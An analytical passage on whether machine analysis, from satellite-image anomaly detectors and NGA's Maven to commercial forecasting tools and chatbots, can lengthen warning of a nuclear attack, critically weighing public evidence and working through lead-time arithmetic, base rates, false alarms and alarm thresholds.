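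A more elaborate method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original. Developers train it on records of ordinary activity, so it rebuilds ordinary records well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error is the anomaly score. The Sudan study uses a version of this method to find burned areas in satellite pictures without labeled examples of fires. This makes the method attractive for nuclear warning, because nobody has labeled examples of preparations for a nuclear attack.

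In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) used anomaly detection to check whether the movements of 2,544 Russian-owned objects in orbit had changed before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They trained a separate autoencoder for each object on public tracking data, using six numbers that describe the object's orbit and its position along that orbit. Between February and August 2021, the models flagged 0.19 percent of observations as anomalous. In the six months before the invasion, they flagged 3.01 percent, about 16 times the earlier share.

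The comparison is seriously flawed as evidence of half a year's notice, because the training data ran until August 23, 2021, and so covered the whole quiet period and none of the six months before the invasion. An autoencoder almost always does better on its training data than on new data. The number of anomalies jumped from 671 in August to 4,297 in September, just after the training data ended, and the rate reached 27.83 percent in the two years after the invasion. Russia may well have moved its satellites differently, but the same rise could appear if nothing unusual happened and the models went out of date as orbits drifted.

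A fairer test would train the models only on earlier data, then run them on years with no war as well as on the months before the invasion. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest also trying the method on military exercises. They traced one striking group of anomalies to a small satellite that a Russian university uses for teaching. They present this as a useful lead for an analyst, which is reasonable, but the analyst would have had to spend time ruling it out.

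### Adding signals and logistics data

Fusion begins with software matching records that share a place, a time or a name. It might link the six trucks to a burst of radio traffic from a guard unit and an order closing a railway line to civilian trains. Even when nobody can decipher the radio messages, their timing, length and origin can show that a unit is busier than usual. The output at this stage is a timeline of linked events, such as these three occurring near the same depot within four hours.

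Language models are useful here because much of this evidence arrives as speech or text. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that training also enables it to translate, summarize and answer questions about documents. It could turn a transcript of an intercepted call into a short English record of who spoke, which place they mentioned and when. Other software could then match that record with the pictures. The model could also search years of reports for similar convoys. NGA expects generative AI, the family of systems that includes language models, to improve its search tools and help analysts discover new types of object.

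A language model writes fluently, which makes its errors hard to spot. It may add a detail that none of the documents contains, or drop a qualification, so that "possible warhead transporters" in an analyst's report becomes "warhead transporters" in the summary. Human writers make the same errors, but a reader can ask them what they meant.

After matching, an analyst or a program has to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Three reports of a convoy are strong evidence if they come independently from a satellite, an intercept and an agent. They are much weaker if two of them summarize the same satellite picture. A program that counts those as three independent confirmations will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence, so it needs a record of where each item came from.

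### Judging what it means

By this point the software may have established that six trucks left the depot, that this is unusual and that a guard unit was active at the same time, but not why. To judge that, analysts have to consider whether the adversary has announced an exercise, whether its leaders have made threats, and what other signs they would expect to see before an attack. Agahi points out that AI systems may lack the political and military context for such a judgment. News reports and diplomatic cables could supply some of that context, but they might not reveal the adversary's intentions.

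Missile detection allows more automation than strategic warning does. Saltini and colleagues describe software that issues an alert when sensor data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Engineers can set those thresholds because they know what a launch looks like, but nobody knows how many trucks, messages and canceled trains indicate an intention to use nuclear weapons.

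ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director in 2025, was confident that his agency could train models to anticipate threats. But he acknowledged that such a prediction needs some corroboration before anyone briefs a senior commander or the president. Corroboration takes time, and people under pressure may be tempted to cut it short. Agahi warns about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them, citing the American strike of February 28, 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

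The last step is the briefing. Someone has to reach the leader, explain the evidence and answer questions, and the leader's advisers may need to gather first. A language model can draft the text in seconds, but it can do little to speed up the rest.

### How much time could machines save?

Lead time is what remains after all these delays:

lead time = time between the first visible preparations and the earliest possible attack − total delay

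The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. "Image review" covers recognizing the trucks and comparing them with normal activity. "Cross-checking" covers fusion and human assessment.

| Step | Hours without machine analysis | Hours with machine analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next satellite pass | 6 | 6 |
| Transmission | 1 | 1 |
| Image review | 12 | 0.5 |
| Cross-checking | 8 | 2 |
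| Briefing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total delay** | **30** | **12.5** |
| Lead time if preparations are visible 48 hours ahead | 18 | 35.5 |
| Lead time if preparations are visible 24 hours ahead | None: 6 hours too late | 11.5 |
| Lead time if preparations are visible 3 hours ahead | None: 27 hours too late | None: 9.5 hours too late |

With 48 hours of visible preparation, faster analysis nearly doubles the lead time, from 18 hours to 35.5, though leaders would have had most of a day without it. The benefit is greatest when preparations take between 12.5 and 30 hours, because only the faster system then gives any warning.

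Both systems warn too late if an attack takes less than 12.5 hours to prepare. Better software could lower that limit to 10 hours at best, because the satellite pass, the transmission and the briefing would take that long even if image review and cross-checking took no time. An attack prepared in three hours, perhaps using warheads from a bunker a few kilometers from the runway, would be over before anyone briefed the president. A government would need more frequent satellite passes to catch it in time, or a source that does not depend on them, such as an intercept.

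The wait for a satellite is also the least predictable delay. If passes come every 12 hours and cloud hides the depot on the first one, the faster system's lead time falls from 35.5 hours to 23.5, and the slower system's from 18 to 6. The 12 hours lost exceed the time that machine analysis saves at the image review step.

The example may understate the value of machines in one respect, because it assumes that an analyst would have opened the picture within 12 hours, when it might have sat unopened for days. Markham told Congress that a single NGA service delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to its users in 2025. Without machine review, probably nobody would examine the images of many places.

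In another respect, the example is too optimistic, because it follows one real convoy through the system as if no other alerts were waiting. A detector that reviews every picture will also flag many harmless convoys, and analysts have to spend time on each one. If ten alerts arrive together and one team spends two hours on each, the last alert waits 18 hours before the team starts on it.

### What the United States is building

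Maven is the main American program for the image review step. The Pentagon began it in 2017 as its flagship AI project, and in January 2023 NGA took over the part that handles satellite and other geospatial imagery. Maven uses object detectors to find and label things in images and video, and passes the results to other military software. Markham said in March 2026 that it had more than 30,000 active users and had produced millions of detections. He also said that automated tools at NGA's regional hubs, including change detection and pattern recognition, now do about 30 percent of basic analytic work.

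Military commands have told NGA that Maven cuts the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent "in some cases". An 80 percent cut would reduce the 12 hours of image review in the example to 2.4 hours, and the lead time would be 33.6 hours instead of 35.5. But 80 percent is the best result, not the typical one, and it applies to finding objects, which is only part of the review. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth said that the delay in running data through the models had also improved by 80 percent in a year. The two figures measure different things, so they do not confirm each other.

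Whitworth also said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). A targeting cell already knows what kind of object it wants to hit and has to find one, while analysts giving strategic warning have to work out why the object is there. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that Maven would speed up their work by as much.

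There is much less public evidence on accuracy than on speed. NGA says Maven has helped with the objective of matching or exceeding human accuracy, but gives no figures. Shabibi (2026) reports in the Intercept article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. This evidence, too, concerns targeting rather than warning. Still, if a detector is fast but its accuracy is unknown, the people at the next step can't know how much checking they will have to do.

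In August 2024 Whitworth said that Maven's growing number of users had begun to slow it down, because its computing capacity was still at its 2017 level. He has since said that NGA is keeping up. But in a nuclear crisis every command would want answers at once, so review times measured on an ordinary day may not be a good guide to how long reviews would take.

A less famous NGA program, ASPEN, is closer to strategic warning. It is a five-year effort, begun in May 2023, to automate the production of intelligence from imagery. It is meant partly to record how adversaries normally behave, so that analysts can anticipate events and get "left of launch", military jargon for acting before a missile is fired. NGA has published no test results showing how often ASPEN succeeds.

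The Pentagon is still looking for fusion software. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026 for software that would combine video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence reports. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for alerts with confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. That record would help prevent the double counting described above. The software must also store several years of data, which would help in learning what is normal at a depot.

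Other parts of the request fit missiles in flight better than slow preparations. The software must show new data within five seconds of receiving them, and preferably within two. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as an aid to missile defense, where operators face fast objects, unclear data and little time. The five-second limit matters a great deal to them but hardly matters for the convoy in the example, because it covers neither the six-hour wait for a satellite nor the analyst's assessment. The request also allows alerts to feed automated workflows, not just human analysts. That may be necessary against a missile, but an analyst would have time to examine an ambiguous convoy.

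US Strategic Command has described its plans for AI only in general terms. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025), its commander at the time told the Senate that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Saltini and colleagues report that Cotton called AI "central" to modernizing nuclear command systems, but the passage on AI in his statement is more modest. There he discusses AI alongside cybersecurity, says that the command needs more data scientists and refers to "opportunities" to move toward using AI in the nuclear system, but does not mention detecting an adversary's preparations.

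Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has been more specific. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he told a conference that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, which would give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. He also said the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, partly because agencies and commands keep their data separate. This would hinder fusion in particular, because software cannot match a convoy with an intercept it cannot access.

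Cotton also promised that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. That covers warnings as well as launch orders, because a warning informs such a decision. But he did not specify what the human has to do. An analyst who reopens the pictures and looks for another explanation would count, but so would an officer who reads a finished alert and passes it on. The officer's check is faster, so it could be hard to resist in a crisis.

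## Has machine analysis given hours or days of warning in practice?

Machine analysis has probably saved hours already. By 2023 the CIA was using software to alert analysts outside working hours when something important might have happened, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). The alert could not describe the event, which was secret, but it prompted the analyst to come in and look that night instead of finding out the next morning.

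Claims of days or more of warning are harder to check. The main public ones concern a US military exercise, a company's forecast of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites the forecast and the Taliban tool as signs of what AI could do. The study, produced jointly by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, also concludes that no system can yet predict geopolitical crises reliably. Both can be true, because a system can be right once, or about one kind of event, without being reliable across crises in general.

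Showing that a machine gave days of warning requires a prediction recorded before the event, a count of false alarms, and a check of what human analysts already knew when the prediction was made.

### Days of warning in an exercise

US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, ran its third Global Information Dominance Experiment from July 8 to 15, 2021. All 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces, took part. The scenario involved a rival great power and threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal.

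In *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck described how software counts the cars in a parking lot at a place that matters to a rival and raises an alert when the number is unusual. The command can then have a satellite take a closer look. VanHerck said his people had been doing this for over a year and that it let them see further ahead: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days."

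The days of warning come mostly from clearing a backlog. VanHerck said the experiment used no new sensors and probably no new technology. The satellites and radars had already collected the data, but analysts might study a piece of intelligence for days before sharing it, or never open a picture. His command had found that about 98 percent of the data from the North Warning System, a chain of Arctic radars, went unanalyzed until the command applied machine learning to the raw signals. If a picture of a crowded parking lot would have waited three days for an analyst, software that counts the cars immediately can report the crowding three days sooner.

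This does not establish that the system could give three days' notice of an attack. VanHerck did not describe a real event that it had caught early. Parking lots also fill up for inspections and conferences, and he did not say how many alerts had been false alarms. Such figures may exist, since the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the experiment is classified. He also did not report a trial in which analysts worked on the same pictures without the software, so his comparison was with the command's ordinary delays.

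The exercise could not settle whether machine analysis gives hours or days of warning in practice. According to The Watch, Northern Command's magazine, real forces responded to simulated threats. Whoever wrote the scenario decided what the enemy's preparations would look like, and a real enemy would not follow that scenario. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) also reports that the commander's decision cycle shrank from days to minutes in some instances. This result is easy to confuse with early warning, but a faster decision cycle helps a commander respond sooner without making the first alert come any earlier.

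One reporter asked whether officers already worried about an adversary might interpret the alerts as confirming their fears. VanHerck thought the opposite more likely, because a commander who learns of a move early can pick up the phone or position forces instead of reacting late. His answer depends on the alerts being mostly right, which the public evidence doesn't show.

### The forecast of Russia's invasion

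Bajak reports that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, claimed to have used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion with 80 percent certainty four months in advance, for a US government client he does not name. The company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images.

Anshu Roy, the company's founder, outlined the method in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). The system, Guardian, detected unusual activity at certain strategically important places. It then identified important people connected with those places and examined their purchases, down to local business transactions where Russian forces were based. Roy said the pattern was typical of people "preparing for the long haul".

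The story may be true, but neither article describes anyone outside the company checking the forecast. Later accounts that seem to corroborate it depend on the company or on a news report that describes no independent check. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the prediction "reportedly accurate" and cite Bajak's article. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, an academic survey of AI in decisions to go to war, write that such systems have "reportedly already been tested". For Rhombus they cite a 2023 article by Roy and Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company.

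The 80 percent figure also can't be judged alone. If a forecaster gives ten different events an 80 percent chance, about eight of them should happen. Checking whether Rhombus's percentages are that reliable would require its other forecasts, particularly those for the spring of 2021. Russia massed troops around Ukraine then too, and Washington had intelligence that Putin might use a speech on April 21 to make the case for military action. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced that its exercises were over. A system that looks for unusual activity near Russian bases should have found plenty that April. If Guardian also gave a high probability of invasion then, its success in the autumn is less impressive.

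Human analysts gave the same warning at about the same time as Rhombus, whose forecast came four months before the invasion, around late October 2021. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes a second Russian troop build-up that began in September and was hard to ignore within a month. At the end of October, the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent Kyiv memos setting out their new assessment. According to The Intercept (2022), Pentagon analysts were warning that autumn that the deployment was much larger and costlier than a bluff would require. The public accounts do not give an exact date for Rhombus's forecast, so it may have come a few days before or after these warnings.

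The governments' warning was more detailed, at least by the winter. In January 2022 the Americans learned that Russia planned to land airborne troops at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv and to kill President Zelensky. People who saw the intelligence told the Taipei Times that much of the most important material came from satellite images and intercepts. None of the intercepted military communications mentioned an invasion, but some involved actions that made little sense without one. Rhombus used only public data, so reaching the same conclusion would have been an achievement. It would have been most useful to a government without its own intercepts.

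Earlier detection would not have persuaded the doubters, because they had already seen the troops. Étienne de Poncins, then France's ambassador in Kyiv, said the French had "all the same information about the troops at the border" but judged Putin's thinking differently. The Pentagon thought the force was too big for a bluff, while several European services thought it was too small to hold a country where, by Russia's own estimate, one person in ten would fight. Poland's intelligence service knew that the units in Belarus were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition, and concluded that they were a distraction from a smaller attack in the east.

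The European services were right that the force was too small, but they assumed that Putin knew it. Washington and London correctly predicted that he would invade, though they expected him to win quickly. A machine that counted every truck correctly would not have settled the disagreement, because both camps would have received the same number.

### Taliban attacks

Raven Sentry was a US military tool for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that Raven Sentry and Rhombus's forecast demonstrate "the clear advantages AI could have" in geopolitical forecasting. But they do not say how far ahead Raven Sentry predicted attacks, how often it was right, who measured its performance or whether human analysts expected the same attacks. The tool may have helped American troops, but without these details it adds little to the paper's case for early warning.

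The Raven Sentry example may not be independent of the Ukraine one. Erskine and Miller list Rhombus separately from the Silicon Valley contractors who worked with US special forces. But Gradient Consulting, which has Rhombus as a client, says in a notice titled *The Economist* that Rhombus built Raven Sentry. If the consultancy is right, both of the study's success stories come from one supplier, which has an interest in promoting them.

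Afghanistan was also a far better place to train such a tool than a nuclear crisis. The Taliban attacked often, so developers could learn from many past attacks and find out within days whether a new prediction was correct. They could also test indirect clues. McChrystal told The National that American forces tracked Taliban activity in the south through the price of fruit. Afghanistan lacked refrigeration, so traders trucked grapes and pomegranates to Pakistan for storage and back again, and bribes at Taliban checkpoints affected the price. Over several seasons, an analyst could compare prices with attacks to see whether the clue worked, which nobody can do with a clue to nuclear attack.

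Bajak reports that Rhombus also says it alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches. This claim is closer to the nuclear problem and would be easier to check, because North Korea tests missiles often enough for someone to count the launches Rhombus predicted, the launches it missed and its false alarms. A published count would be better evidence than the Ukraine forecast, although North Korea may not try as hard to hide a test as it would an attack.

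### How far ahead the models look

Balakrishnan and colleagues did not run the systems against each other. They reviewed three years of research, examined commercial tools and interviewed officials, academics and companies in Britain and the United States, mostly in the autumn of 2024. Their conclusion that no system consistently predicts geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy is therefore an informed judgment, not a test result. They found models of three kinds:

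| What the model predicts | How far ahead it looks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a country is to become unstable | Years | Ranking countries by risk |
| How an expected event will turn out | Weeks or months | Forecasting an election from polls and economic data |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks, often a week or less | Estimating where troops in Ukraine or near Taiwan will go next |

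The range in the middle row reflects an inconsistency in the study, which gives months in its summary table but weeks in its text.

A leader worried about a nuclear attack needs to know whether a particular government will do something it has never done, and do it this week. None of the three kinds of model was built to predict that. Models that look years ahead do not give years of warning. One might rate Niger as less stable than Denmark, but the study points out that few policymakers need a model to know this. Election models start from a known date. Location models come closest to what strategic warning requires, but developers aim them at places where governments already expect trouble.

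The study gives two reasons for slow progress, one of which is a shortage of data. Most conflict datasets hold a few dozen cases, or a few hundred at best, while the researchers would like tens of thousands, with conditions and triggers recorded consistently. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where cyclones are also rare but are extreme versions of ordinary storms, so forecasters can learn about them from the ordinary ones. Wars do not grow out of ordinary politics so predictably. Existing data also overrepresent places that have fought recently. Researchers at Conflict Forecast, an academic project that analyzes six million news articles, told The National that about 90 percent of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one in the same country. A model can therefore do well by predicting that wars will resume while learning very little about how a long peace ends.

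The other obstacle is that wars are started by individuals, who are hard to model. A leader may act on impulse, seize an opportunity or lie to his own staff. Only a handful of Russians knew of the plan to invade Ukraine until a couple of weeks beforehand, and in December the Americans still had no firm evidence that Putin had made a final decision. The CIA has experimented with using AI to help analysts anticipate foreign leaders, but even excellent secret intelligence may not reveal what a leader will choose. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment when a conflict breaks out.

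The researchers therefore recommend a more modest use of AI, which is to track the conditions that make conflict likely and, once a shock has occurred, quickly work out what might follow. They compare this to mapping the dry wood in a forest without predicting when someone will strike a match. For nuclear warning, however, predicting the trigger matters a great deal, because many of the conditions for conflict between Russia and the United States are always present.

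They also suggest a fair way to test future systems. Developers would give a model only the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor or the Arab Spring, see what it predicted, and then do the same for crises that ended without conflict. The crises without conflict matter most for warning because they show how often the model would have raised a false alarm. With a language model, testers would also have to make sure that its training data did not reveal how each crisis ended.

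### Can general-purpose AI forecast better?

The study acknowledges that much more capable AI could change its conclusions, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since 2024. They might also avoid part of the data problem. A good human forecaster has not seen a nuclear war either, but can reason from history, politics and the day's news. A language model that reasoned as well could do the same for hundreds of countries at once, without a purpose-built database of conflicts.

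According to *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026), the Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots when strikes on Iran would occur and published their answers on February 25, 2026. Grok correctly picked February 28. ChatGPT chose March 3, Gemini March 4 to 6, and Claude March 7 or 8.

The three days' notice of war could easily have been luck, because the four chatbots' answers covered seven different days. If the strikes had been equally likely on any of the 14 days after the article appeared, there was a 50 percent chance that at least one chatbot would be right. The newspaper also asked when the strikes would happen, so the chatbots did not have to predict whether they would. It did not put the same question to experienced human forecasters, so the test cannot show whether Grok predicted the date better than they would have.

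A proper contest would give machines and skilled people the same questions on the same day and score them over hundreds of answers. A machine that won would deserve attention from intelligence agencies, especially for questions that analysts have no time to study. But its score would come almost entirely from events that happen fairly often. A forecaster who had predicted "no nuclear attack" every day since September 1945 would have a perfect record but would be useless as a warning system. Winning would show good general judgment, but agencies would still have to guess whether that judgment extended to nuclear attack.

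### Learning without an example

Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. No state has ever carried one out. This lack of data affects hand-written rules as well as machine learning. An analyst can program an alert for empty missile garages but doesn't know whether empty garages would precede a real attack. A machine-learning system has no examples of such attacks to train on, so it can't find a better indicator that way.

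They think the problem is worst when an attack comes without a preceding crisis. Intelligence services can follow a large mobilization, but the leaders ordering it may not have decided whether to attack. The mobilization also does not show whether those leaders are planning a strike or fear one, as Soviet leaders did in the early 1980s.

The best reply is that anomaly detection needs only records of normal activity, not examples of attack. Horowitz and colleagues accept much of this themselves. They compare it to computer security, where older programs search for known signatures of malicious software and newer ones can detect suspicious behavior that nobody has catalogued. Records of normal activity at a nuclear depot are plentiful, because its operations are routine almost every day.

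Although no one has recorded the preparations for a nuclear attack, states have rehearsed many of the steps. In exercises, Russia has moved warheads, dispersed launchers and practiced loading bombers. Software can learn to recognize each of these steps from real examples. But it has no examples of the steps leading to an attack, so it cannot learn which combination of them should cause alarm.

This makes anomaly detection useful for directing attention. An analyst with 500 sites to watch can start with the five that changed overnight. But the analyst still has to work out what the change means, and sometimes nobody can do that in time. In April 2023, Conflict Forecast detected a surge in discussion of military activity in the Russian media. At the time, the surge could have meant a new offensive, a new round of conscription or nothing significant. Two months later the Wagner mercenary group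 mutinied, and even then one of the project's researchers said only that the surge might have signaled it.

*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the danger of warnings arriving before people understand what they mean. Its example is the Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after a new Taiwanese president took office. Taiwan reported significant air and naval activity, and governments across the region watched for escalation. An anomaly detector would have been right to flag the ships and aircraft, but its users would still have had to work out what China intended.

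These detectors are also hard to test. A government can run one over ten peaceful years and count the false alarms, but it can't count missed attacks because there weren't any. Testers could insert invented preparations into the data, but that would only measure how well the system catches the kinds of attack they imagined. In 1973, Israel's analysts would have tested such a system with a bombing campaign that Egypt had already dropped from its plans. A detector could also work as designed and still raise no alarm before an attack with silo missiles.

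These gaps affect how much of the warning time leaders could use. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2020, where participants doubted that any nuclear state would strike first on an algorithm's forecast alone. They expected governments to wait for something tangible, such as the detection of missiles. Rautenbach is less sure that governments would wait in a crisis, and objects that waiting for missiles would defeat the purpose of the forecast. The objection is too strong, since a government could use the days to consult or move its forces without firing anything. But even then, it would need some reason to believe the forecast. Linda Weissgold, who led analysis at the CIA until 2023, told Bajak that no president would ever accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation.

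## How often would a warning be false?

In ordinary times, almost every warning that a state was preparing a nuclear attack would be false, even if the system that raised it rarely made mistakes, because real preparations are much rarer than those mistakes. In a crisis, a warning could be much more credible or only slightly more, depending on how much innocent military activity the crisis sets off.

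The false alarm rate is the share of periods without attack preparations in which a system warns of them. People can easily confuse it with the share of warnings that are false, which can exceed 99 percent even when the false alarm rate is 0.1 percent.

### The effect of a low base rate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For a warning, it combines the false alarm rate, the detection rate (the share of real preparations the system catches), and the base rate (how often real preparations occur in a given period).

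share of warnings that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose real preparations occur on one day in 1,000 years, and a system checks for them daily. It detects 95 percent of real preparations and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without them. A thousand years contain about 365,000 days, so the system would raise about 365 false alarms and would probably detect the one real case. About 0.26 percent of its warnings would be correct.

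For half its warnings to be right, the system could raise only about one false alarm every 1,050 years, and nobody could run a test long enough to confirm that rate.

A warning with a 0.26 percent chance of being right is still worth following up with another picture. Before the warning, the chance of real preparations that day was about one in 365,000, so the warning has raised it nearly a thousandfold.

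Once in 1,000 years is only a guess. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been greater than 50 percent, or at least 1 percent a year if the risk was constant. But Lundgren included wars that begin by accident or misperception, which might involve no attack preparations to detect. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to calculate a probability from them. They thought it would take too much guesswork, partly because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

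Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that even estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred can be useful. Here, a tenfold difference in how often real preparations occur would not change the conclusion that most warnings would be false. About 2.5 percent of the imaginary system's warnings would be right if real preparations occurred once in 100 years, and about 21 percent if they occurred once in ten years.

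### What changes in a crisis

A long-run average is a poor guide to the probability of an event in a particular week. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with baseball. Cleveland had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8 percent of the time, but bookmakers gave it a 17 percent chance in 2018 because it had a good team. Similarly, when two nuclear states are close to war, analysts should start with a probability much higher than the long-run average.

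Suppose that in a crisis the chance of real attack preparations is 1 percent on any given day. If the system still gives a false alarm on only one in 1,000 days without such preparations, about 91 percent of its warnings will be right. But the false alarm rate will probably rise in a crisis, because both sides may send missiles into the forests and put extra guards on their depots for fear of an attack. If these defensive alerts raise the rate to 20 percent, only about 4.6 percent of warnings will be right.

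| Situation | Chance of real preparations that day | False alarm rate | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 in 365,000 | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Crisis, with no change in the false alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Crisis, with defensive alerts | 1% | 20% | 4.6% |

Developers could easily miss this change because they would have measured the false alarm rate in peacetime. Most training data will also come from peacetime, as McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department. They describe a program that gives too much weight to routine changes in an adversary's force movements and passes its results to a second program, which prepares warnings for leaders. The leaders would see only the second program's conclusion and might not learn that it rested on a misreading of routine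 activity.

The 1 percent starting figure would most likely have to come from officials' judgment. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, explains that such judgments are hard to check because important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and governments often classify the most important judgments. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which concerns the American nuclear warning system, acknowledges that the figures may be "fuzzy" when so little evidence supports them.

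Giving leaders a range would therefore be more honest. If officials think the daily chance is between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the false alarm rate is 20 percent, the chance that a warning is right is between about 0.5 and 20 percent. Describing the chance in words can hide that uncertainty. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader asking an AI system whether there is evidence that a nuclear attack is "likely". The system answers yes because it counts anything above 50 percent as likely, but the leader understands the word to mean a higher probability.

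### Several signs with one cause

Analysts seldom rely on one indicator. Whether five signs of an attack are much more convincing than one depends on how the signs are related.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a state is preparing an attack, or odds of 1 to 99. Then trucks leave a warhead depot, a guard unit sends more radio messages, a railway closes to civilians, launchers leave their garrison and officers lose their weekend leave. Each of these five indicators is three times as likely if the state is preparing an attack as if it is not. If the indicators are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three, and together they multiply the odds by 243. The odds are now 243 to 99, which is about a 71 percent chance that the state is preparing an attack.

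But a single large exercise, such as NATO's Able Archer 83, could produce several of these signs at once. If one exercise caused all five signs here, the last four add no evidence beyond the first, because they would have appeared anyway. Counting the five as one sign gives odds of 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. The probability will often lie between the two figures, because some exercises close no railways and some attacks might not either.

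This mistake is harder to catch than counting one satellite picture twice. The five observations might all be accurate and come from different sensors. A record of each report's source would then show no duplication, even though the same event caused all five.

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) offer a partial remedy, a warning model that uses Bayes' rule to update the chance of an attack as signals arrive and treats sources that depend on one another as a single source. They tested it on the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. That one case needed about 14,000 probability estimates, most of which a computer filled in using simple rules. Software makes it practical to handle that many estimates, but an analyst still has to recognize which signals to group together.

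### Where to set the alarm

Someone has to choose the threshold score at which a detector triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real preparations but raises more false alarms. The table shows three possible thresholds for the imaginary system. The middle one has been used so far, and the crisis column assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same during a crisis.

| Threshold | Real preparations missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right, ordinary times | Share of warnings that are right, crisis |
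|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100 | About 7 a year | 0.014% | 33% |
| Middle | 5 in 100 | 1 every 2.7 years | 0.26% | 91% |
| High | 40 in 100 | 1 every 274 years | 14% | 99.8% |

A leader who wants to be certain before acting will prefer the high threshold, because in a crisis its warnings would almost always be right. But it would also miss two in five real attacks, which supports Copple's argument that waiting for unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

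The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. The simplest rule is to warn when the chance of an attack exceeds the harm from responding to a warning divided by the harm from suffering the attack unprepared. For Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell set the harm from an unprepared fleet at 1 and the harm from an alert at 0.00001, so even a chance of one in 100,000 could justify a warning. Their model recommended a warning on December 2, five days before the attack, even though its estimate of the chance of an attack on Hawaii within a week was still only 2.5 percent on December 6.

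They acknowledge that this result depends heavily on the costs, which they had to supply themselves because they could not find them in the historical record. Their model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alarm can be premature but never false. That was reasonable in late 1941, when American leaders thought war with Japan was inevitable, but it would not be in a nuclear crisis, since every one so far has ended without a nuclear attack. Sending the Pacific Fleet to sea mainly meant losing some training, whereas a nuclear alert could alarm the other side.

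It therefore makes sense to have several thresholds for acting on a warning. Even a very doubtful alarm can justify taking another satellite picture. The probability at which a leader might strike is a separate and far more dangerous threshold.

As false alarms accumulate, people also stop taking alarms seriously. One every 2.7 years would hardly tire anyone. But if the system watched 500 sites, and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alarm on a quiet day, there would be at least one false alarm on 39 percent of quiet days. An analyst who has investigated 100 harmless convoys may only glance at the next one. If tired analysts dismiss half of all alarms at random, they catch less than 48 percent of real preparations instead of 95 percent, and the warnings they pass on are no more reliable than before.

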